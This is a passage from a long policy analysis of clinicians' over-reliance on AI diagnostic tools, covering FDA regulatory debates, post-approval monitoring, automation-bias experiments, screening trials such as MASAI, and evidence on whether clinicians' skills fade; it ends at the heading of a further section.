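Opponents can also argue that if the first version beat unaided care, and the company would run the same test and make the same improvement just as quickly with the tool on sale, patients would gain nothing from waiting. Supporters of testing before approval need some reason to expect that the company would put off the work, or that clinicians' habits would be harder to change after launch. But a test that fits into the existing development schedule causes no delay, and under the formula, any improvement is then a gain.

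### Professional judgement

Clinicians hold licences, answer for their decisions and often have information about a patient that the software lacks. Opponents of a new requirement argue that regulators should therefore make sure a tool performs as described and leave its use to the clinician. US law already gives practitioners wide freedom to use a legally marketed device as they judge best. A strict limit on over-reliance could erode that freedom if, for instance, companies responded by making physicians type a justification before accepting any recommendation.

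Some industry comments also treat the clinician as a safeguard. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and healthcare providers, told the FDA that human involvement mitigates risk, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The Chamber wants the FDA to consider whether a person reviews the output before clinical action is taken, and how qualified that reviewer is. Both positions are reasonable if the reviewer catches errors, and a test of reliance would check whether that happens.

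Providers' comments give the objection limited support. Vaidya reports that provider groups want developers to be accountable for generative AI devices. According to Eglovitch, the American Medical Association broadly welcomed the FDA's 2025 draft on AI devices and urged the agency to finish it. The association praised better labelling and clearer performance information. It did not endorse mandatory reliance tests, but its comments suggest that physicians think evidence about a tool helps their judgement.

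The objection is stronger against requiring countermeasures than against testing for over-reliance. Showing volunteer physicians some wrong recommendations in a test does not restrict how any physician practises. But a forced delay or an extra confirmation step affects thousands of consultations, including those in which the physician was right to accept the recommendation immediately.

### Sparing the low-risk tools

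Supporters can answer much of the cost argument by limiting the requirement to tools whose errors could cause serious harm. Makers of other tools might submit only a short written analysis, consistent with the graded range of evidence in the FDA's generative AI paper.

Opponents reply that nobody has convincingly drawn the line between information and advice that directs action. The Chamber supports the paper's two-axis approach to risk but objects that this boundary "is not self-evident". It also fears that a slight difference in how a company describes its product could lead to a much heavier regulatory burden. Companies might then design products to avoid the stricter category instead of to reduce the danger to patients.

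Comments on other AI rules propose very different ways to decide which tools need the most scrutiny. AdvaMed would focus oversight on complex models such as deep neural networks. The American Hospital Association, writing about monitoring after sale, would focus it on diagnosis and treatment and exclude clinical decision support, MedTech Dive reports. Al-Faruque describes an American College of Radiology proposal to vary controls by clinical impact, users' qualifications and users' ability to intervene. The table applies these ideas to an invented tool that uses a simple statistical formula to warn ward staff about sepsis.

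| Organisation | Basis for the line | Where the sepsis tool might fall |
|---|---|---|
| AdvaMed | Complexity of the model | Lighter rules, because the formula is simple |
| American Hospital Association | Purpose of the tool | Unclear, because it supports a decision but also helps diagnose disease |
| American College of Radiology | Clinical impact, and who can catch an error | Stricter rules if ward staff are unlikely to notice a missed case |
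| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Consequences of an error, and human review before action | Stricter for the consequences, lighter for the review |

Complexity is the least useful of these criteria for judging the risk of over-reliance. A low score from a simple formula can falsely reassure a nurse as easily as one from a neural network. The severity of the harm and the chance of catching an error are more relevant, and regulators already make similar judgements when they ask whether a task is critical. Difficult borderline cases would therefore be a better reason to publish worked examples, as the Chamber requests, than to have no requirement.

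The Chamber would prefer that the evidence required increase gradually with risk, and it lists "the degree of user reliance" among the factors that should affect how much a company supplies. But a regulator cannot know how much users rely on a new tool until somebody has watched them use it. A small pilot with a few clinicians and some deliberately wrong outputs could give a first indication, and the company would run a larger study only if the pilot's results were concerning.

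## The case for controlling over-reliance after approval

A study done before approval records how clinicians use a tool that is new to them. Over-reliance may develop later, after they have seen several hundred correct outputs and decided that checking is a waste of time. It may also become serious in one hospital and never appear in another. On this view, regulators should put most of their effort into studying how clinicians use a tool after approval.

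### The same tool in different hospitals

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, is a leading advocate of monitoring AI tools in use. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) points out that even software that never changes performs differently from one hospital to the next and usually gets worse with time. Some hospitals lack the staff to follow up a recommendation, and an alert that helps on one ward can be a nuisance on another. When COVID-19 reached hospitals in 2020, tools for predicting sepsis became much less accurate because the mix of patients changed within months. Price also cites a finding that 43% of AI device recalls came within a year of clearance.

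In the earlier example, the loss from over-reliance was five patients in every hundred at Hospital A and 20 at Hospital B. No developer could have measured the loss at Hospital B before that hospital started using the tool.

Tests in simulated settings may also mislead. In *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory*, Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025) argue that most research on how people work with AI comes from laboratories, which leave out time pressure, distractions, local routines and tight budgets. They see the same weakness in the usability rules for medical devices. They cite, for example, a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that researchers observed in clinics in Thailand. The software rejected many images that human readers could have assessed, so staff had more work and patients waited longer.

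That example shows the value of observing a tool in use, but it concerns image quality, not over-reliance. Wekenborg and colleagues do not compare how much the same clinicians trust a tool in a laboratory and in a clinic. Volunteers in a laboratory may check the tool's output more carefully than usual because they know researchers are watching, or less carefully because no real patient will suffer if they are wrong.

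For measurement in clinics, Wekenborg and colleagues propose a set of tools cheap enough to use with hundreds or thousands of doctors:

- short questions, on a phone or inside the AI software, about stress, mental effort and trust in the system
- smartwatches or similar sensors that record heart rate and other signs of strain
- structured observation, possibly by video, of how clinicians use the software
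- questionnaires about each clinician's experience and attitude to AI

Most of these measures record the clinician's experience of using the tool. But a radiologist can feel calm and confident while making a mistake, so a high trust score indicates over-reliance only if investigators also know whether the software was right. Wekenborg and colleagues think the error rates used in laboratory studies are fairly easy to measure in clinics too. That seems optimistic, because laboratory researchers prepare the correct answers in advance and a busy clinic often doesn't have them.

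### Price on the clinician as last check

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that this leaves too much oversight to the individual clinician. The FDA reviews a tool centrally and a hospital may test it locally, but both rely on the clinician to catch the remaining errors.

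In an interview with Michigan Law, Price said that clinicians are often not very good at checking AI output. They lack the time to double-check, many trained before medical schools taught anything about AI, and they are prone to automation bias. Some places have no suitable clinician. A tool that lets a rural clinic diagnose eye disease loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to confirm every result. In *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, Price (2024) describes regulators as picturing a well-trained expert with time to review each recommendation, when the real user may just pick the top item on the list.

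The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes Price's alternative. For now, regulators and hospitals should give clinicians a clear and limited role, with training and continuing support. A hospital should decide, for example, whether it wants a clinician to check a diagnosis for accuracy or explain it kindly to the patient. With Advisor Pro, a clinic might ask the physician only to confirm that the patient's other drugs have not changed. In the long run, Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to test tools with minimal clinician oversight, so that a tool has to be safe even if nobody corrects it. Experts would audit random samples of the tool's work after it is sold.

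This only partly supports those who would wait until after approval. Price wants monitoring of the clinician and the software together, but developers would have to test a tool with minimal oversight before selling it. That requirement would also exclude some useful products. A tool that finds 75 of 100 patients would do worse than a clinician who finds 80, but under the assumptions of the hospital example, the two together would find about 88 if the clinician reviewed every case independently.

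A less drastic option is to make the clinician's review effective. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who list four conditions for human judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. The hospital mostly controls time and authority, and can withdraw them at any point after approval.

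### What incident reports contain

The FDA already collects reports of harm from devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Clinicians and patients have no duty to report. Price notes that manufacturers submit almost 97% of reports.

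Macquarie University researchers, whose finding on human factors and harm appears earlier, examined 266 reports about machine-learning devices, dating from 2015 to October 2021. They classed 248 as problems with the device and 18 as problems with its use. Patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 use problems (56%) but only 33 of the 248 device problems (13%).

This fourfold difference provides little evidence about over-reliance, though advocates of closer attention to users often cite it. Eleven of the 18 use problems were mistakes in operating a device, such as wrong settings or a badly positioned patient. The other seven involved using a device in a way its maker had advised against. In five of those, people having a heart attack consulted a home heart monitor that cannot detect one and got a reading of normal rhythm. None of the 18 was a case of a clinician accepting a wrong recommendation.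 The researchers gave each event a single main cause, so they would probably have classed an accepted wrong dose as an algorithm error.

A larger study has the same gap. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, and 91% described malfunctions. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. The database also doesn't record how often clinicians use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse events for only 36 devices, about 5% of those it covered.

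The other 95% are not necessarily safe. Suppose GI Genius and the endoscopist both miss a polyp, and another hospital diagnoses cancer three years later. For a report to reach the FDA, somebody would have to suspect the old colonoscopy, find out that the software was running, and establish that the polyp was visible on the screen but the software hadn't marked it. They would also have to consider the miss reportable, even though the software normally misses some polyps.

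Babic and colleagues explain that many AI problems are visible only across a group. A tool that gives one healthy patient an 80% chance of disease may be working properly, but if only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate have the disease, the tool is overestimating the risk. Similarly, a department that accepts 40 of a tool's 50 errors has a problem that no single report would show.

*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives more general reasons why harm goes unreported: staff do not connect it with a device, do not know how to report it, or work where reporting is unusual. A clinician who approved the wrong output may also prefer not to draw attention to it, because the decision was formally theirs.

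### Measures that would reveal more

Software can easily record whether clinicians accept its output, but a hospital could miss over-reliance if it takes a steady number of overrides as proof that clinicians are checking. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians override it in 2%. In 1,000 cases, there are 50 errors and 20 overrides. Even if every override corrected an error, clinicians still accepted 30 of the 50 errors.

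| Out of 1,000 cases | All overrides right | Half right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| **Errors accepted** | **30 (60%)** | **40 (80%)** | **50 (100%)** |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 | 10 | 20 |

In general, if the tool errs in a share *e* of cases and clinicians override it in a smaller share *o*, they accept at least 1 − *o*/*e* of its errors. An accepted error is over-reliance only if the clinician would have got the case right without the tool. If clinicians working alone would have got 60% of the 50 cases with tool errors right, they could have caught 30 errors. With the tool they caught at most 20, so at least 10 of the accepted errors were over-reliance.

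A higher override rate would not show that clinicians are catching the tool's errors, since clinicians who override 5% of outputs might be rejecting only correct ones. The hospital also needs to know the tool's error rate among its own patients, which may differ from the developer's figure. When a detection tool flags nothing, the clinician may have no output to accept or reject, so the log may not record the cases in which omission errors occur.

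Override rates are still useful as a warning. If a physician approves 400 insulin doses in a row and spends three seconds on each, the clinic should find out why. A fall in the override rate from 8% to 2% over a year, with no change in the software or the patients, would also be a reason to investigate.

A hospital can test how clinicians respond to AI errors by **inserting known cases** into their work. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A radiology department could add old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses to the normal reading list, attach deliberately wrong AI drafts, and count how many drafts the radiologists sign. This measures over-reliance directly, provided the department chooses cases that radiologists usually read correctly alone. It must also keep the false reports out of real patients' records. The method suits images better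 than consultations, because a physician who expects to see a patient would soon notice that the patient was invented.

**Periodic unaided reading** tests for over-reliance using real patients' X-rays. Radiologists might read a random tenth of their X-rays and record an opinion before seeing the AI draft, then decide after seeing it. If the hospital later establishes the right answer, it can see when radiologists dropped a correct opinion after seeing the draft. These readings would also show whether their unaided skill was declining. But radiologists who have just recorded an opinion may treat the draft more critically than usual, so the hospital would also want colleagues to re-read some reports that were signed in the ordinary way.

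Both methods need more cases than one might expect. In the earlier invented plan for the X-ray program, independent radiologists re-read 2,000 signed reports from five hospitals. If 5% of the drafts were wrong, each hospital would contribute about 20 errors. If radiologists at one hospital accepted eight of their 20, the true acceptance rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. The main reason to monitor after approval is that hospitals differ, but a sample this size could reveal only very large differences between them.

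Re-reading 1,000 X-rays at one hospital would turn up about 50 errors. At two minutes each and $300 an hour, the radiologists' time would cost about $10,000, not counting the work of establishing the right answers. A department could insert 50 wrong drafts for much less, although it would still have to prepare them.

### Who would do the watching

Developers know how to design these checks, but hospitals have the patients, records and staff. In the October 2026 comments that Vaidya describes, provider groups wanted developers, not doctors, to be accountable for generative AI devices, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls for rules designed around clinician oversight.

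The providers have a good argument about responsibility, but a developer cannot measure over-reliance after sale without the hospital's cooperation. A sensible division would have the developer design and pay for the checks, and the hospital supply the data and correct the problems within its control.

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), written on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, responded to an FDA request for ideas on measuring AI performance in use. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the association wants the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices, fit new duties into existing rules, and address the shortage of monitoring resources. The association would also exclude clinical decision support, so its plan could miss many of the tools that clinicians might over-rely on. Individual clinicians seem more willing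 to accept oversight. The Regulatory Review reports that many respondents to an American Medical Association survey said medical AI needed more of it.

Money is a serious obstacle to continuous monitoring. Price says insurers rarely pay for it, so poorer hospitals cannot afford it and richer ones have little reason to do it. Price cites an estimate of $90,000 for validating a single kidney tool and fitting it into a hospital's routine. Price suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, could pay for AI use on condition that hospitals share data on how well it works. Hospitals would share successes as well as failures, so if one department found a way for radiologists to catch most of the AI's mistakes, others could copy it.

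### More uncertainty now for more monitoring later

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before approval if the company monitored the device more closely afterwards. One reason is that these devices can change after they are sold. According to Lenz, the forms of monitoring the FDA suggests include repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance.

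Sample reviews could detect over-reliance if the reviewers saw both the software's output and the clinician's final decision. If they saw only the output, they would learn how often the software was wrong but not how often anyone noticed. Repeating benchmarks or tracking the software's accuracy would also miss over-reliance.

The exchange benefits patients only if monitoring leads to a correction quickly enough. At Hospital A, the tool helps nine more patients a year, and a better screen would raise that to 11. The company can delay the launch by *D* months to test and improve the screen, or sell the tool immediately and improve the screen after *m* months. If it sells first, two patients a year miss out on help until the screen is improved. If it waits, 11 a year miss out until the launch. Selling first is therefore better if 2*m* is less than 11*D*. If the delay would be six months, selling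 first is better as long as the company fixes the problem less than 33 months after launch.

That is a generous allowance, and it makes a strong case for monitoring when a tool already improves on unaided care. But if nobody looks for over-reliance, it may never be corrected, and in that case patients would have been better off waiting, measured over the tool's five-year life. At Hospital B, the tool does harm in every month of use. A regulator deciding whether to accept this trade-off would therefore want some evidence before sale that clinicians do better with the tool than without it.

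The regulator must also be able to act on what it learns. Lenz says the FDA has previously suggested that later data could make up for uncertainty at approval, but has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach as a whole would almost certainly require changes to the law. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes a narrower change. The FDA would keep its review before sale and add inspections afterwards for devices whose outputs give objective grounds for concern. That criterion could miss over-reliance, because a tool's outputs can be consistent even when clinicians have stopped checking them.

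A company that has promised to monitor over-reliance also has little reason to look hard for it. The approval would therefore need to state how many wrong outputs the company must test clinicians with, by what date, and how often clinicians can accept those outputs before the company must change the screen or stop selling the tool.

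## How much harm over-reliance does

Clinicians who see a wrong output from an AI tool usually make worse decisions than they otherwise would, and in some experiments much worse. Yet in large trials, clinicians with AI tools often do better than clinicians without them. Both findings can be true because the experiments concentrate on cases the tool gets wrong, while the trials average over all cases, most of which the tool gets right.

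### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included checking a model's answers. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

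Physicians offered the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the altered ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the altered group. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the altered group probably never saw the errors.

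These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases didn't contain one. If the whole difference arose in the three altered cases, the gap there was about 23 points. But the averages also overstate over-reliance, because the comparison group had good advice, and a physician who ignored a wrong recommendation would still have lacked that help. Isolating over-reliance would have required a third group with no AI.

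*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did include such a comparison. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. In 140 consultations, a tool from the company Medsys AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the physician anything. The researchers could therefore count how often physicians reached the tool's wrong answer without having seen it.

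The tool's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. When physicians could see it, their first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When they couldn't, it matched in 19 of 47 (40%). A case that misleads the software often misleads a physician too, so much of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway. The difference between the two groups may be over-reliance, but the study was too small to rule out chance. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI.

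Wrong advice can affect one part of a decision and leave another intact. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which breast-imaging residents saw misleading estimates of cancer risk. Their classification of the images did not get significantly worse, but their decisions about how to manage the patients did. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A test that scored only the classification would have missed most of the harm.

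### Wrong marks and missing marks on images

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) systematically reviewed how often automation bias occurs, what affects it and what reduces it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites their work as documenting the bias in clinical decision support. Some of the early evidence came from studies of simple software. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors overall.

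In the best-known experiment with AI, published in 2023, Dratsch and co-authors asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They showed the radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

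Sánchez accepts that this shows radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but doubts that the drop would be the same size in ordinary screening. The AI system was fictitious, no patient's care depended on the answers, and 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than radiologists would see from a real product. Like the Pakistani trial, the study compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice.

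*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, came closer to measuring over-reliance itself. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. They worked first alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool whose mistakes were real. The final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark.

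On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool, or from about ten cancers found to five or six, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers could have avoided these omission errors, since most of them had found the same cancers unaided. The unaided round always came first, so any general loss of care in the second round would also appear as an effect of the tool.

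The readers' eye movements changed much less. On the missed cancers, their eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and stayed for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Looking less carefully may explain only part of the loss. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

False marks did not make readers less accurate, as Dratsch's experiment would suggest they should. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers' specificity, the share they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% with the tool. The tool gave each mark a score, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram with marks scored from 10 to 35 out of 100, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the tool. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) concluded that a clean AI result may carry the highest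 risk of a missed cancer.

Later studies conflict on how much experience protects readers from over-reliance. Taib's experienced readers still lost 32 points on the cancers the tool missed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some with false AI findings. On those scans, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With three readers in each group, the study can't show that experts are immune, but it suggests that they dismiss false marks more easily than they notice what the tool failed to mark.

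Two other studies compared clinicians with their own unaided performance. In one, Jabbour and co-authors surveyed hospital clinicians in 13 US states about patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged two cases alone before seeing any AI predictions, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. McKnight's Senior Living reports that their unaided accuracy was 73.0%. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased one. At those rates, using the biased model on one case cancels the benefit of using the standard model on about four.

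The losses were smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with students losing 9.6 points. People may be harder to mislead once they have committed to an answer, but the X-rays and software also differed from those in the other studies.

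| Experiment | Comparison for wrong AI output | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, cancers the tool missed | The same readers without AI | −32 |
| Jabbour and co-authors, biased model | The same clinicians without AI | −11 |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, all participants | The same people before seeing the AI's opinion | −5 |
| Dratsch and co-authors, inexperienced radiologists | The same group with right suggestions | −60 |
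| Dratsch and co-authors, very experienced radiologists | The same group with right suggestions | −37 |
| Qazi and colleagues, errors in half the cases | Other physicians with unaltered advice | −12 |

Compared with unaided work, using a tool lowers performance by about 5 to 32 points on the cases it gets wrong. That range is too wide to give a typical value for a new product. The largest reported loss uses performance with good advice as its baseline instead, so it does not measure the harm done by over-reliance.

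Wrong advice from people can also mislead clinicians. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers attributed identical wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms that either an AI or a colleague had already read. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI, so radiologists may defer to each other more than to software. But the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose, so final accuracy was lower with an AI first reader (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%).

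### Trials in which clinicians with AI did better

The strongest evidence on the other side is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

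Radiologists with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and made 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final results and adds a measure closer to patient harm, interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a screening that did not detect them and before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Some grew after the screening, but others were visible and the radiologist missed them.

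| Result in MASAI | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial supports a weaker claim, because the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and they did.

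This is still reassuring, because over-reliance had plenty of opportunity to occur in the trial. A woman whose cancer the AI scored as low risk would usually have had one reader instead of two, and that reader would have seen few or no marks. If omission errors had been very common in such cases, the interval cancer rate should have risen. Radiologists might have found some of the 1.55 cancers per 1,000 without the AI, but the trial shows only the net result.

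Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which software that marks polyps raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Most of the gain came from adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres.

Results in routine practice have been more modest. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists who used GI Genius, and measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Among the six experienced ones, it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which was not a significant change. The experienced group might have gained nothing because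 they already found most polyps of that size, or because some of them ignored the software.

Most studies in the wider literature report positive results, including 121 of the 140 that Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. The reviewers warn against treating this as a success rate, because the studies measured very different things, often in controlled settings, and few followed what happened to patients.

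The benefits are less certain in open-ended diagnosis. In a 2024 trial by Goh and co-authors, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians therefore lost far more by not using its correct reasoning than they could have lost by accepting its errors.

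Vaccaro and co-authors found in a meta-analysis of experiments from many fields that, on average, a person and an AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people were stronger than the AI, and worse when the AI was stronger, because people then overrode it when it was right. Medical Economics describes the same pattern and cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI also did not outperform the better of the two alone.

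Vaccaro's test requires the clinician and the tool together to do better than either would alone, which is a harder standard than the one most regulators care about. At Hospital A in the earlier example, the two together fail the test because they find one patient fewer than the tool alone, even though they find nine more than the clinician alone. The test is more relevant when a hospital could realistically let the tool work alone.

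### How a tool can mislead clinicians and still help them

The Spanish simulation shows both effects. The table below counts how often the physician's first diagnosis was correct when the tool's suggestion was right and when it was wrong. The row for wrong suggestions comes from subtracting published totals. It assumes that the tool always offered a main suggestion and that, whenever that suggestion was right, a physician's correct diagnosis matched it.

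| First diagnosis correct | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Tool was wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| **All consultations** | **61 of 120 (51%)** | **79 of 140 (56%)** |

Physicians who saw the suggestions gained about 18 points in first-diagnosis accuracy when the tool was right and lost about 18 when it was wrong. Because the tool was right more often, they gained about 6 points overall. If wrong suggestions had done no harm, the gain would have been about 12 points. On these figures, over-reliance halved the potential benefit, although the numbers are small and even the overall gain in first diagnoses was not statistically significant. The study's main measure, whether the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three, did improve significantly, from an adjusted 62% to 75%.

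Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *h* the accuracy clinicians lose when it is wrong, and *g* the accuracy they gain when it is right. Clinicians do better with the tool when (1 − *e*)*g* is greater than *eh*, or equivalently when *e* is less than *g*/(*g* + *h*). In the Spanish study, *g* and *h* are nearly equal, so the tool could be wrong in almost half of all cases before physicians did worse with it. In the X-ray study, where people gained 13.4 points and lost 4.8, the limit would be about 74%. Neither limit is realistic for daily practice, because clinicians would presumably stop relying on a tool that was wrong so often, and both *g* and *h* would shrink.

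The same arithmetic reconciles Taib's experiment with MASAI. Imagine 1,000 women with breast cancer and a tool that marks 900 of the cancers and misses 100. If radiologists would find 71 of the missed cancers on their own but find only 39 with the tool, over-reliance delays diagnosis for 32 women. The tool makes up for this if it helps radiologists find 32 more of the other 900 cancers, an improvement of 3.6 percentage points. A programme could therefore detect more cancers overall even if, among the cancers the tool misses, its radiologists overlook nearly half of those they would have found without it.

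However, the gains and harms fall on different women. A tool that misses one type of cancer more often than others would shift harm onto patients with that type, even if the programme's overall results improved.

It would help to know which cases are most at risk. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the tool raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 in the easiest. But they defined difficulty by how physicians without the tool had done in the same study. Any case those physicians happened to do badly on would count as hard, and the group with the tool would tend to do better on it by chance alone. The pattern needs a separate test before it can be taken as a warning against using AI for simple problems. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study that points to a danger in difficult cases, where an AI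 assistant led pathologists to follow its wrong suggestions even though it improved their overall performance.

### Whether skills fade

The evidence most often cited for deskilling is a 2025 study by Budzyń and co-authors at four endoscopy centres in Poland, which is the source of the fall in adenoma detection that Vaishya and Vaish describe. The researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it.

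Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors. If exposure to AI caused the fall, the endoscopists detected adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unaided colonoscopies because of it.

The main objection is that nobody assigned colonoscopies to the two periods at random. The patients in the later months may have differed in ways the records don't show, and detection rates could have fallen for seasonal or organisational reasons. Three months is also too short to tell whether a change lasts. Sánchez regards the result as an early signal, which seems right because 6 points is a large fall, but one uncontrolled comparison can't establish its cause.

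The Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Its 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without GI Genius, then with it, then without it again. Among the experienced endoscopists, the share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least five millimetres fell from 28.3% in the first phase to 27.2% in the last. Among the less experienced, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. Six endoscopists did worse in the last phase, five did better and two stayed about the same.

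This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it appears. For the experienced group, the range of plausible results includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Trainees also improve with practice, so a gain from experience could hide a loss from using AI.

Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the studies addressed different questions. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Both results could be correct if endoscopists become less vigilant while they routinely use AI and recover after they stop. A third study, by Okumura and co-authors, found no drop in unaided detection after a hospital introduced the software, but the study lasted three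 years, so the endoscopists' growing experience could have masked a decline.

A temporary loss would still matter to a hospital that uses AI for only some colonoscopies. It would matter less to one that uses AI for all of them, except when the system fails. But an endoscopist there whose own search has become less thorough will also find fewer of the polyps that the software misses, and the hospital will have no unaided colonoscopies to reveal the decline.

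### What is known about patients

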